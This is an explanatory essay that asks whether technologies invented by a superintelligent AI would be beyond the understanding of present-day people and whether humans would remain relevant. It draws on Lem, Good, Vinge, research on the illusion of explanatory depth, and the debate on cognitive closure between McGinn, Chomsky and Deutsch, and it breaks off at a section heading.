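# Would technologies invented by AI be incomprehensible to people today, and would humans still be relevant?

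## The claim and the argument behind it

Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to invent technologies that nobody alive today could understand. Some of them add that humans would then stop mattering, because people could not improve or steer the machines, medicines and theories around them, and what happened next would no longer depend on them. Versions of this view appear in science fiction, academic papers and public statements by AI executives. The first claim is about what people could understand, and the second is about what role they would have left. The second does not follow from the first without further argument.

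*Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000), a short story written as an editorial in a scientific journal, describes such a technology. Human scientists in the story use a portable neutrino detector to study a giant collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, but none of them can say how the detector works. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, so physicists normally need very large instruments to detect them. The portable detector's inventors are "metahumans", people whose brains a gene therapy altered before birth. When metahumans publish their science, the translations into human language puzzle even the most brilliant ordinary readers. The claim is that technologies invented by AI would put people in the same position.

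*Superintelligence* means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including invention. This is a higher standard than OpenAI's stated goal of "artificial general intelligence". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of that goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could do that without ever inventing anything. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply.

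*Present-day people* are humans with today's brains and today's knowledge. Brains and knowledge are separate limits on what people can understand. In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, the narrator imagines sending a modern letter back to an Egyptian of the time of Amenhotep. Even in translation, the Egyptian would lack the words and concepts to follow it. But nothing in the example suggests that the Egyptian has a worse brain than ours, and with enough schooling the same reader might understand the letter. Whether present-day people could understand an invention is therefore a separate question from whether they could learn to.

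Writers on the subject differ on how much they allow humans to change. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, assumes "no cyborgs and no biohacking", so human bodies stay roughly as they are while knowledge, culture and tools go on developing. Others let the brain change too. In a 2008 interview, published after his death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge granted that the unintelligibility of the future might be a moot point if humans became smarter on the way there. Vinge recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec making the same reply in 1982, saying, "I intend to ride that curve". But someone who has upgraded their mind to keep up is no longer a present-day person in the sense used here.

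### Lem, Good and Vinge

Lem wrote about a civilisation that runs on devices nobody understands in *Summa Technologiae*, his 1964 book about the far future of technology, before any AI could invent such devices. People once understood both what simple tools like hammers and bows were for and how they were put together. The division of labour split up that knowledge, so that some people operate a device, others only use it, and a few know its design principles. No living person understands every device in use, but the combined knowledge of society's members still covers them all. Lem thought that cybernetics, then a young science of control and self-regulation, could end even this collective understanding by producing a "black box", a device whose users know what goes in and what comes out, while nobody knows what happens in between.

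Lem explained why anyone would build such a thing by discussing an "intelligence amplifier", a proposal he credited to the cyberneticist Ashby. The machine would increase people's thinking power as a crane increases their lifting power. Lem argued that an engineer who tried to build one from a complete plan would fail, because the plan would already fix the limits of the machine's intelligence. Engineers might instead work without a plan, assembling a system out of parts they did not understand and judging it by its results. Similarly, someone who jumps over a ditch does not first measure gravity and their own muscle strength. Their nervous system carries out mathematics that they could not write down. Lem also pointed to an experiment in which someone fed powdered iron to ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, so that a magnetic field could influence their movements. This was a crude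 control system, although nobody could have drawn a construction diagram of its components.

Lem wrote that the designer of a black box would not know how it worked, mainly because the designer would not need to. He did not argue that the knowledge would be out of reach, so his claim is milder than the one his successors made. They may not have known about his claim, because the book received little attention, as Brown (2026) recounts in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, and a full English translation came out only in 2013.

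The British statistician I. J. Good gave the reason to think that machines would take over invention. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition assumes the machine could explain at least one important thing in terms people could use.

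Good also distinguished the first ultraintelligent machine from later ones, which other machines would design. He thought that a theory of the brain he was developing would partly explain how the first one behaved. He did not try to predict how the later ones would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he did not say that people would fail to understand those principles once they saw them.

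Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, did later say something of the kind, and gave the idea its best-known form. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He borrowed the word "singularity" for its arrival, when people would have to discard their old models of the world. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep their stories consistent with known science, had noticed the effect early. They extrapolated as diligently as they could and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". The unknowable, which earlier writers could place millions of years away, now seemed close.

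Vinge based his claim on a comparison between humans and animals. Animals adapt to new problems mostly at the pace of natural selection. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to make another jump of that size. He accepted Good's reasoning but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which would think like a human but much faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which would differ in kind. To illustrate the gap, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

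Vinge thought people would struggle to understand the world after the singularity even if the outcome were friendly. In the version of his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he kept on his university's website, he imagined a superhuman servant that granted every safe wish, and supposed that people would then live in "a new universe we never really understood". He put the point more strongly ten years later, telling the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

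### The argument in four premises

Lem, Good and Vinge each supply pieces of the following argument, but none of them sets it out step by step.

1. AI will come to make most inventions.
2. Some of these inventions will be beyond the understanding of present-day people.
3. People cannot foresee what these inventions will be.
4. People who neither understand nor foresee the technology around them can neither contribute to the world nor direct it.

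Conclusion: humans stop being relevant.

Premise 1 is Good's premise without the intelligence explosion. It allows AI to come to make most inventions either suddenly or gradually over decades, and "most" leaves room for human inventors to carry on. Industry leaders now say such things openly. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that AI could soon "become the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", in a post that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. By then AI had settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. A model disproved the Jacobian conjecture in the summer, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*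 (November 2026). Daily life had changed much less. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* described people in July commuting and collecting their pay as before, and quoted one writer who had expected machines that design warp drives but had got a tool that writes excellent code.

Premise 2 uses the word "some", so a single invention of the right kind would make it true, but the argument needs such inventions to be common or important enough to shape the world people live in. Recent papers raise this possibility without claiming it will happen. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on forms of machine thought that humans may not share, describes possible "technologies whose design principles we struggle to conceptualize". *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), a physics paper, suggests that AI systems could develop new kinds of mathematics that they can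 pass on to one another but cannot explain to people, in which case waiting for humans to catch up might only slow research down. It also argues for AI that does explain itself. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), on scientific discovery, says that if AI made discoveries on the scale of the great scientific revolutions, people might struggle to evaluate or even comprehend its theories. These papers don't settle whether people would lack a theory that somebody could teach them or the kind of mind that could understand it.

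Premise 3 concerns what people can know about an invention before it exists, while premise 2 concerns what they can understand about it afterwards. Conitzer gives a thought experiment in which both foresight and understanding fail. Suppose that ants had made humans serve them and had arranged for humans to feel deep satisfaction whenever they killed an anteater. The humans might respond by breeding anteaters on enormous farms, then releasing them beside the colonies and spearing them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them later, because they cannot form the concept of an anteater farm. Conitzer contrasts this with the standard cautionary tale about an AI that turns every available resource into paperclips, a disaster that people can foresee and would understand if it happened.

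The other three premises describe technology and what people know about it, while premise 4 is about what follows for people's place in the world. It has two halves, one about contributing and one about directing. Vinge supported the first with a trend in which automation takes over higher and higher levels of work, and truly productive work falls to an ever smaller elite, until technological unemployment becomes a serious problem. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) gives the reason for the second most compactly. People cannot contest or correct what they do not understand, so "control without understanding is not self-determination". The conclusion is about relevance, which can mean doing useful work, deciding what happens or mattering morally, but premise 4 bears on only the first two.

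A person can accept one of the premises and reject another without contradiction. If AI made nearly every invention but explained each one well enough for people to follow, premise 1 would be true and premise 2 false. Failing to foresee an invention also doesn't prove that people can't understand it, since a surprising invention can be simple to grasp once somebody describes it. Conversely, people may correctly expect a cure for some disease and have no idea how it will work.

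Chiang's story shows how premise 2 could hold while premise 4 fails. Its human scientists have given up hope of making original discoveries, and now interpret metahuman texts and take metahuman devices apart. Some people in the story call this a waste of time, like researching bronze smelting when traders can already supply steel tools. The fictional editorial disagrees, arguing that human researchers may notice uses that the metahumans overlooked, because the metahumans' advantages make them unaware of ordinary human concerns. Its example is a therapy that would let adults gradually raise their minds to the metahuman level, which metahumans might never think to look for. If the editorial is right, people who cannot understand the frontier of science can still contribute to it.

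Premise 3 does not depend on AI. Vinge traced the word "singularity" to a conversation between the mathematician Stan Ulam and John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, which Ulam described in the 1950s. They had talked about technology progressing ever faster towards a point beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress by human inventors.

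## What it means to understand a technology

According to Premise 2, there will be inventions that present-day people cannot understand, but "understanding" a technology can mean several things. Someone may recognise what a device is for, know how to use it, or predict what it will do. They may also know how to explain the principle behind it, check that it works, repair it, or design a new one. People often have some of these abilities without the others, so they could understand an invention in some of these senses but not all.

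Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability, distinct from the feeling of having grasped something. A person who understands a thing can work out what would happen if something about it were different, such as what a car would do if its brake fluid leaked away. The more of these what-if questions they can answer, the deeper their understanding. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and a person can understand one aspect of a thing without understanding others. One person knows the hardware of a personal computer, another knows a single program, and most people just use the software. To avoid confusion, Ylikoski recommends asking exactly what a person understands about the computer.

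The table shows roughly who has each ability for three familiar technologies.

| Ability | Phone | General anaesthesia | Jet engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what it is for | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| Using it | Nearly everyone | Anaesthetists | Pilots |
| Predicting what it will do | Users, in everyday conditions | Anaesthetists, for the most part | Pilots and engineers |
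| Explaining the principle | Engineers, each for some of the parts | Nobody completely | Engineers |
| Checking that it works | Users | Anaesthetists, with some doubt | Mechanics and test engineers |
| Repairing it | Technicians | Anaesthetists, who can adjust a dose | Mechanics |
| Designing a new one | Large teams | Drug researchers | Large teams |

Most people can do about half of these things with a phone. With anaesthesia and jet engines, they can do little more than say what each is for. In everyday English, the same question can be about how to use a technology or how it works inside. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, and an answer about short-range radio waves would not help.

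A jet engine draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas rush out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. As it leaves, the gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. A passenger could learn this in a minute, but it would not help them replace a cracked turbine blade. Experts disagree about how much explanation is enough. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) write in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that engineers design aircraft wings with mathematical models that work well, even though scientists who develop the models admit that they cannot fully explain them. Other experts object that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, already supply the explanation. Shiffrin and colleagues reply that having the equations hardly demonstrates deep understanding, and that manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels. The wind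 tunnel tests are weak evidence that deep understanding is missing, because an engineer could know exactly which equations apply and still find turbulent air too complicated to calculate.

Doctors use general anaesthesia without a complete explanation of how it works. More than 300 million patients a year receive it, according to a figure from *The Lancet* cited in *Windows to Consciousness*. William Morton used ether successfully in 1846. Around 1900, Meyer and Overton's work suggested that anaesthetics act on lipids, the fatty substances in cells. Researchers later turned to ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave nerve cells. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* reports that it is still unclear which of these molecular targets matter most.

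Even checking that an anaesthetic works is hard. Kordas (2026) points out in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* that a patient who doesn't react during surgery and remembers nothing afterwards may still have been having experiences, because people can have experiences without responding or forming memories. Ketamine in particular may let internally generated experience continue.

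A discovery or device is *verified* when people have shown, by a method they accept, that it is correct or works, whether or not anyone can say why. It is *understood* when some people can also explain it, challenge it and build on it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* makes a similar distinction, and notes that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation of how it worked. An invention by a superintelligence could also be verified but not understood, and people would still be able to use it.

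### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of which of these abilities they have. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the feeling that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. The experimenters used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to teach participants to rate their own on a seven-point scale. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. According to Ylikoski, they re-rated their original knowledge after each of these stages.

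The ratings fell strongly, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. Later researchers used data from two of the studies to estimate the effect at 0.49 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread in people's ratings. The illusion was weaker for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films, and for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't account for all of it. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports that people explaining a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct parts.

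According to Ylikoski, Keil suggested four reasons why people overestimate their understanding of how things work. When a device is in front of them, people can see much of how it works, and they may mistake what they can see for what they know. They may also confuse levels of explanation. For example, someone who knows that brakes stop a car may feel they know how the brake lines and pads do it. Explanations have no obvious end point, so it is hard for people to test their own understanding. People also seldom have to explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

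Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon also makes people lower their ratings of how well they understand an unrelated one. So part of the fall in ratings may come from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a specific gap in their knowledge of zips. Education doesn't remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as Wi-Fi.

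Scientists are probably prone to it too, although Ylikoski offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. Shiffrin and colleagues recount that in the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but the reason he gave in words would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

People think they understand today's technology better than they do. Someone who imagines a future full of machines they couldn't explain may already have appliances in their kitchen that they can't explain.

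### What one person knows and what a community knows

Some people, however, can explain how a flush toilet works. Keil argues that science succeeds despite the gaps in each scientist's knowledge because scientists have learned to rely on what other people know. Most cognitive scientists who use functional magnetic resonance imaging, a way of scanning brain activity, have only a modest grasp of how the signals become a picture. A molecular biologist may depend on experts in X-ray crystallography, bioinformatics and organic chemistry, and each of those experts depends on others. Keil calls these chains of deference. They work only if people can tell whom to trust, but that takes much less knowledge than doing the expert's job.

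A community can therefore understand a thing that none of its members understands completely, and Lem thought people had understood their technology in this way up to his time. But a group whose members understand none of the parts doesn't understand the whole either. For premise 2 to be true, an invention would have to be incomprehensible even to specialists who had divided the work among themselves. It isn't enough that most scientists couldn't understand it. People can also overestimate how much the community understands, as they do with their own understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues describe an "illusion of explanatory completeness", in which people admit that they don't understand something but assume that the best experts do. A patient who assumes that the anaesthetist knows exactly how the drug works is making this mistake.

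*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Which elements matter can vary from person to person, because one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds trivial. Missing just one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, so a phone is opaque to almost everyone who owns one.

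Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. His main example is the computer simulation, in which a machine calculates step by step how something such as a fluid will behave. Most simulations do so much calculation so fast that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand the process. Humphreys contrasts this with large scientific projects, where no single member understands all the work but the members collectively do.

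The obstacle to understanding in Humphreys's account is the amount of calculation, and nothing in the account implies that any single step would baffle a competent programmer. People may also find another way to reach the same result. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can now solve approximately, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

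Opacity need not prevent people from trusting a result, either. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) consider machine-learning methods that could turn radio telescope data into pictures of black holes. They argue that astronomers can establish whether such a method is reliable without knowing how it works, as long as other methods can independently check its results. In the terms used above, astronomers would have verified the method without understanding it. Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about existing simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because the opacity of those simulations reflects how little astronomers understand the object itself.

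### Four reasons for not understanding

Whether people could come to understand an invention depends on why they don't understand it now. There are four main reasons, and they call for different remedies.

*Missing background* means that people lack facts or theories that they could learn. This is why most people cannot explain how a phone works. Everyone can lack the same background if nobody has thought of the theory yet. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes earlier work on an "alien space of science", which consists of coherent research ideas that existing research communities were unlikely to come up with. Although these ideas are called alien, scientists can express and evaluate them as soon as somebody formulates them.

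An invention is *too large to survey* when people can follow each step but there are more steps than a person can get through. Humphreys's simulations are like this, and so are the calculations inside large neural networks, the systems behind most current AI. To understand such an invention, people would need a summary of the calculation or another way to reach the answer, and they might not find one. Teaching them more facts would not shorten the calculation.

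Inventions are *too many to absorb* when people could understand each of them but can't study them as fast as they arrive. Astronomers have a small version of this problem with data. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, observes for only about a week a year. Its analysts can handle any given batch of data, but they already have a backlog. Doboszewski and Elder note that the collaboration made its 2019 image from data collected in 2017, and its 2024 image from data collected in 2018. Planned extensions would raise the observing time to about three months a year.

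*Cognitive closure* means that a mind of a given kind cannot form the concepts that an idea needs, however long it tries. Lacking a concept or a word for it today is not enough to show closure, because people may form the concept later. For example, Russian speakers must choose between different words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can learn the distinction even though they call both blue. *Xeno-Interpretability* raises the possibility that language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, but leaves the question to experiments. Even if models do use them, researchers might be able to locate such a distinction inside a model, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it means. Closure would rule out explaining an invention, but people might still be able to use and test it.

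Several of these reasons can apply to a single invention, but it matters which ones do. Teachers can supply missing background. When there are too many inventions to absorb, more specialists could divide them up. But no amount of time, teaching or help would overcome closure if the limit applies to every human mind, so closure is the only one of the four that would put an invention permanently beyond human understanding. The claim that AI will invent things nobody could ever understand requires closure, or at least an invention too large for any summary to make manageable. The weaker claim that people today would be baffled at first requires only missing background.

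Other writers divide the causes differently. Doboszewski and Elder cite Burrell's list: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Scale corresponds to being too large to survey, and technical illiteracy is a case of missing background. Secrecy is a separate problem because it depends on what the inventor chooses to reveal, not on what people can follow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to accounts that trace opacity to people's limitations, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. That may be right about opacity in general, but Premise 2 is about what people can understand, so their limits are what matter here.

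### The air conditioner and the nuclear bomb

The best-known illustrations of incomprehensible technology take an ordinary modern device back in time. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses an air conditioner. It uses the term *strong cognitive uncontainability* for cases where an agent knows facts that we don't and can use them to form strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful. Being outplayed at chess is a weaker case, because players worse than the chess computer Deep Blue can't predict its exact moves but know all the rules that make those moves work.

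People in the 11th century might have understood a plan to cool a house by running cold river water over its surfaces. If someone had shown them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have seen a loop of pipe and a pump, but not a way to cool a house, because they did not know how pressure affects temperature. The machine circulates a fluid that evaporates indoors, taking heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the air outside, so it releases its heat there and turns back into liquid.

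The example works only if the machine is not running and nobody explains it. If the 11th-century household saw it running on a hot day, they would feel the cold air and know at once what it was for. Within an afternoon they could learn to switch it on, check that it worked, and predict that it would cool another room. They still could not explain, repair or design one, but neither can most people who own one. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, expects that most passers-by would claim to understand a refrigerator, which works on the same principle, but would fall silent or stammer when asked to explain it in detail. People today recognise an air conditioner mainly because they have seen one before.

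Suppose somebody teaches the household for a year. They already know that wet skin feels cold in a breeze, so the teacher could begin with evaporation and then let them feel a hand pump warm up as it compresses air. Electricity would take longer to explain, but a water wheel could drive the compressor in the meantime. By the end of the year, a good student could probably explain the principle and work out why a leaking machine had stopped cooling. Even a student who understood the machine would find it much harder to build one, because no workshop of the time had the tools and materials to make the parts. Nobody can run this experiment, but something close to it happens all the time. Children today are born knowing no more physics than children in the 11th century, with much the same brains, and some of them become refrigeration engineers.

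Clarke's third law, from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, says that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." This is often true when people first encounter a technology. But whether a device looks like magic depends on what the person looking at it has learned, and the law doesn't imply that they could never learn how it works. An air conditioner, for example, would stop looking like magic partway through the year of lessons.

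A nuclear bomb seems a harder case. Someone could write to a 16th-century reader, who knows about gunpowder but lives before Newton, that a certain rare metal consists of tiny particles. Each particle can split and throw out fragments that split others, and with enough of the metal in one place, the splitting spreads far faster than fire through gunpowder. The reader might well follow this, but they would have no way to check it, no good reason to believe it and no hope of building the bomb. They would have gained one of the seven abilities and little else. Understanding the principle also would not help their country in a war against an opponent that had the bomb.

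This reader is unusually well prepared. Most people in the 16th century could not read, and many could do only simple arithmetic, so a short letter about atoms would have meant nothing to them. They lacked schooling. Plenty of people whose grandparents could not read have since learned nuclear physics, and nobody thinks their brains had to change first. But "could understand it if taught" may mean years of teaching, which becomes a serious obstacle if many such inventions arrive at once.

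In all these cases, both the inventors and the baffled observers are human. The 11th-century household and the 16th-century reader were confused because they lacked theories that other humans later worked out and now teach to teenagers. A chimpanzee looking at the same air conditioner might never understand it, even with teaching. The human observers' confusion therefore doesn't by itself support the claim that AI will invent things no human could ever understand. But these cases can't refute that claim either, because humans invented both the air conditioner and the bomb, so neither could depend on a concept that human minds are unable to form.

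## Whether some inventions would be beyond any human mind

Past inventions cannot settle whether cognitive closure exists, but several philosophers have argued on more general grounds that human minds must have limits of this kind. The term comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who pointed out in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that a problem may be closed to one kind of mind and open to another. Armadillos, for example, cannot solve elementary arithmetic problems, but humans can. McGinn calls this *relative* closure. A problem is *absolutely* closed if no possible mind could solve it. Only relative closure would put people at a disadvantage, because a superintelligence could not solve an absolutely closed problem either.

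### The case for closure

Applied to inventions, the argument for closure has four premises.

1. Human minds have an innate structure, which they owe to biology.
2. A structure that enables a mind to form some concepts prevents it from forming others.
3. Some truths about the world require concepts that human minds cannot form.
4. An AI with a different structure could form those concepts and base technologies on them.

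In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) thinks that anyone who accepts modern biology has to accept the first two. He compares the mind to the body. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Rats cannot learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Chomsky sees no reason why humans should be an exception. He distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not. A mystery for one species may be easy for another. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that humans can match only with sophisticated instruments. Critics call this view "the new mysterianism", but Chomsky considers it a truism.

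The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an evolutionary reason for the same conclusion. He argued that natural selection works against waste, and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children, so it would not have favoured brains able to understand all of it. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) summarise this argument in *The end of science?* before arguing against it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed more generally that every finite cognitive system, whether it evolved or not, has built-in structure that restricts what it can represent. There must then be thoughts that humans are "unequipped to think". Fodor called this condition *epistemic boundedness* and considered the idea of an unbounded mind incoherent. If he was right, a superintelligence would also be unable to think some thoughts, though not necessarily the same ones that humans cannot think.

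A mind can be bounded in ways other than lacking a concept. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds limits on how a mind can combine its concepts, on which hypotheses it would ever come up with, and on the machinery it thinks with. These limits would have quite different consequences for people living with a superintelligence. For example, if humans could understand a hypothesis but would never have thought of it, the AI could tell them.

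Fodor also assumes that a mind's structure fixes which concepts it can have. But people acquire many concepts by relying on experts and instruments. Someone who has never studied physics can wonder how heavy a quark is, because physicists have settled what the word refers to. People might likewise be able to refer to something an AI had discovered, and ask questions about it, long before any of them could explain it. This is a good reply to the claim that there are things humans cannot think about at all, but a weaker reply to the claim that there are things they cannot understand, since the person wondering about quarks still doesn't know any physics.

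Premise 3 is harder to establish, because human concepts could have limits that don't exclude anything people need to know. McGinn argues that nothing in the idea of reality guarantees that human minds can understand all of it, but this shows only that some of it could be beyond them. To show that some of it actually is, he offers one detailed case, how the brain produces consciousness.

McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why brains are conscious. People could look for P through introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection doesn't reveal how experience depends on the brain. When people study the brain, they perceive an object in space whose parts also occupy space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could ever make the link to consciousness intelligible. Scientists do form concepts of things they can't observe, but in his view they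 do it by extending what they can observe. They arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining an ordinary object made very small. Extending observations of the brain would only yield more physical properties of the same general kind, never P. McGinn concludes that P is real, not mysterious in itself, and permanently out of human reach.

The weakest step in McGinn's argument is his account of how scientists form concepts. Quantum mechanics describes the state of a particle using *probability amplitudes*, which are complex numbers whose squared magnitudes give the probabilities of different measurement outcomes. Nobody arrived at these by imagining a smaller version of an everyday object. Boudry and colleagues also point out that to be sure people will never solve the problem of consciousness, McGinn has to know something about consciousness, something about the human mind, and why the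 two don't match. Yet his own theory implies that people know very little about consciousness.

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, it is unclear how much that implies about technology. General anaesthesia is probably the best example of a technology that depends on P, because a complete explanation of it would include how the brain produces the consciousness that the drugs remove. Closure would mean anaesthetists could never have that explanation, but they could keep using the drugs without it.

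McGinn's argument also gives less support to premise 4 than it may seem to. He says that a large increase in general intelligence would not help. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and P would still baffle them, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. An AI far better than humans at human kinds of thinking would also fail unless it formed concepts in a different way. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, suggests that either we are not smart enough for the problem or we are "smart in the wrong way". A superintelligence is by definition smarter than people, but neither McGinn nor Chomsky claims to settle whether it would be smart in a different way. Chomsky says only that a differently structured intelligence *might* find human mysteries simple.

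### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people are *universal explainers*, meaning that they can come to understand anything that anyone can explain. If so, closure doesn't exist for humans, and they could in principle follow any explanation a superintelligence had.

The laws of nature forbid some physical changes, such as sending a message faster than light. Deutsch argues that every other change is achievable, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if a change were impossible no matter what anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and the explanation for it would be another law forbidding the change.

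This leaves open whether humans can acquire the knowledge. Deutsch argues that they can, because their ability to create explanations frees them from the limits of their biology. Human bodies, for instance, cannot make vitamin C. Other primates that can't make it fall ill if their surroundings don't supply it, but humans found out what they were missing and now produce it in factories. Deutsch thinks people could overcome limits on the mind in the same way, by building computers if progress required more memory or speed than a brain has.

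Deutsch then considers a suggestion by the astronomer Martin Rees that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if Rees means brains are too slow or have too little memory, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If Rees means that human minds are unable in some deeper way to understand what other minds can, Deutsch says this amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

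The first half of the dilemma relies on a well-established result about computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any calculation that any other such machine could, if it had the right program and enough time and memory. Modern computers are universal in this sense, and so is a person with a pencil, a rulebook and an endless supply of paper. As far as anyone knows, a universal computer can also simulate any physical process to whatever accuracy is needed, including the processes in a brain or an AI. The argument from there to universal understanding would go like this:

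1. A superintelligence's thinking is a physical process, so a universal computer could simulate it.
2. A person with enough paper and time is a universal computer.
3. So a person could simulate the superintelligence working out and understanding a new theory.
4. So a person could understand the theory.

The last step doesn't follow. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. Someone doing this by hand at one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years, and at the end would have no idea why the model produced that output. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding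 any of them. Even if the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese, which Searle denied, the person still doesn't, and the question here is what the person understands.

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, includes more familiar examples. One contributor says that, given an infinite notebook, they could probably calculate an enormous value of a mathematical function by hand and still be unable to say anything meaningful about the result. Another says that a child in kindergarten could learn every symbol manipulation that Boolean logic requires. But the child would not know why they were doing it or how it related to anything else, and could not work it out again if they forgot it.

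Another contributor rightly points out, in Deutsch's defense, that he distinguishes universal computation from universal explanation. Deutsch describes the ability to explain as something beyond the ability to compute, and he doesn't think today's computers have it merely because they are universal. But Turing's proof is about computation. It shows that certain machines can compute anything that any other machine can. If explaining takes more than computing, that proof no longer supports the claim that humans can explain anything that any other mind can, and there is no comparable proof that does.

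The second half of the dilemma confuses the claim that no human can explain something with the claim that nothing can explain it. McGinn insists that the true theory of consciousness contains no miracles and would be as ordinary as the theory of how the liver produces bile, if only humans could grasp it. Deutsch has good reason to distrust appeals to hidden explanations, because people can use them to excuse any failure to explain something. But a superintelligence could provide evidence that such an explanation exists. Suppose it used a theory to predict the results of a thousand new experiments correctly and to build working devices, and tried for decades to teach that theory to the best physicists, but none of them could follow it. Closure would then be a reasonable hypothesis, and it would not imply anything supernatural.

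### The chimpanzee analogy

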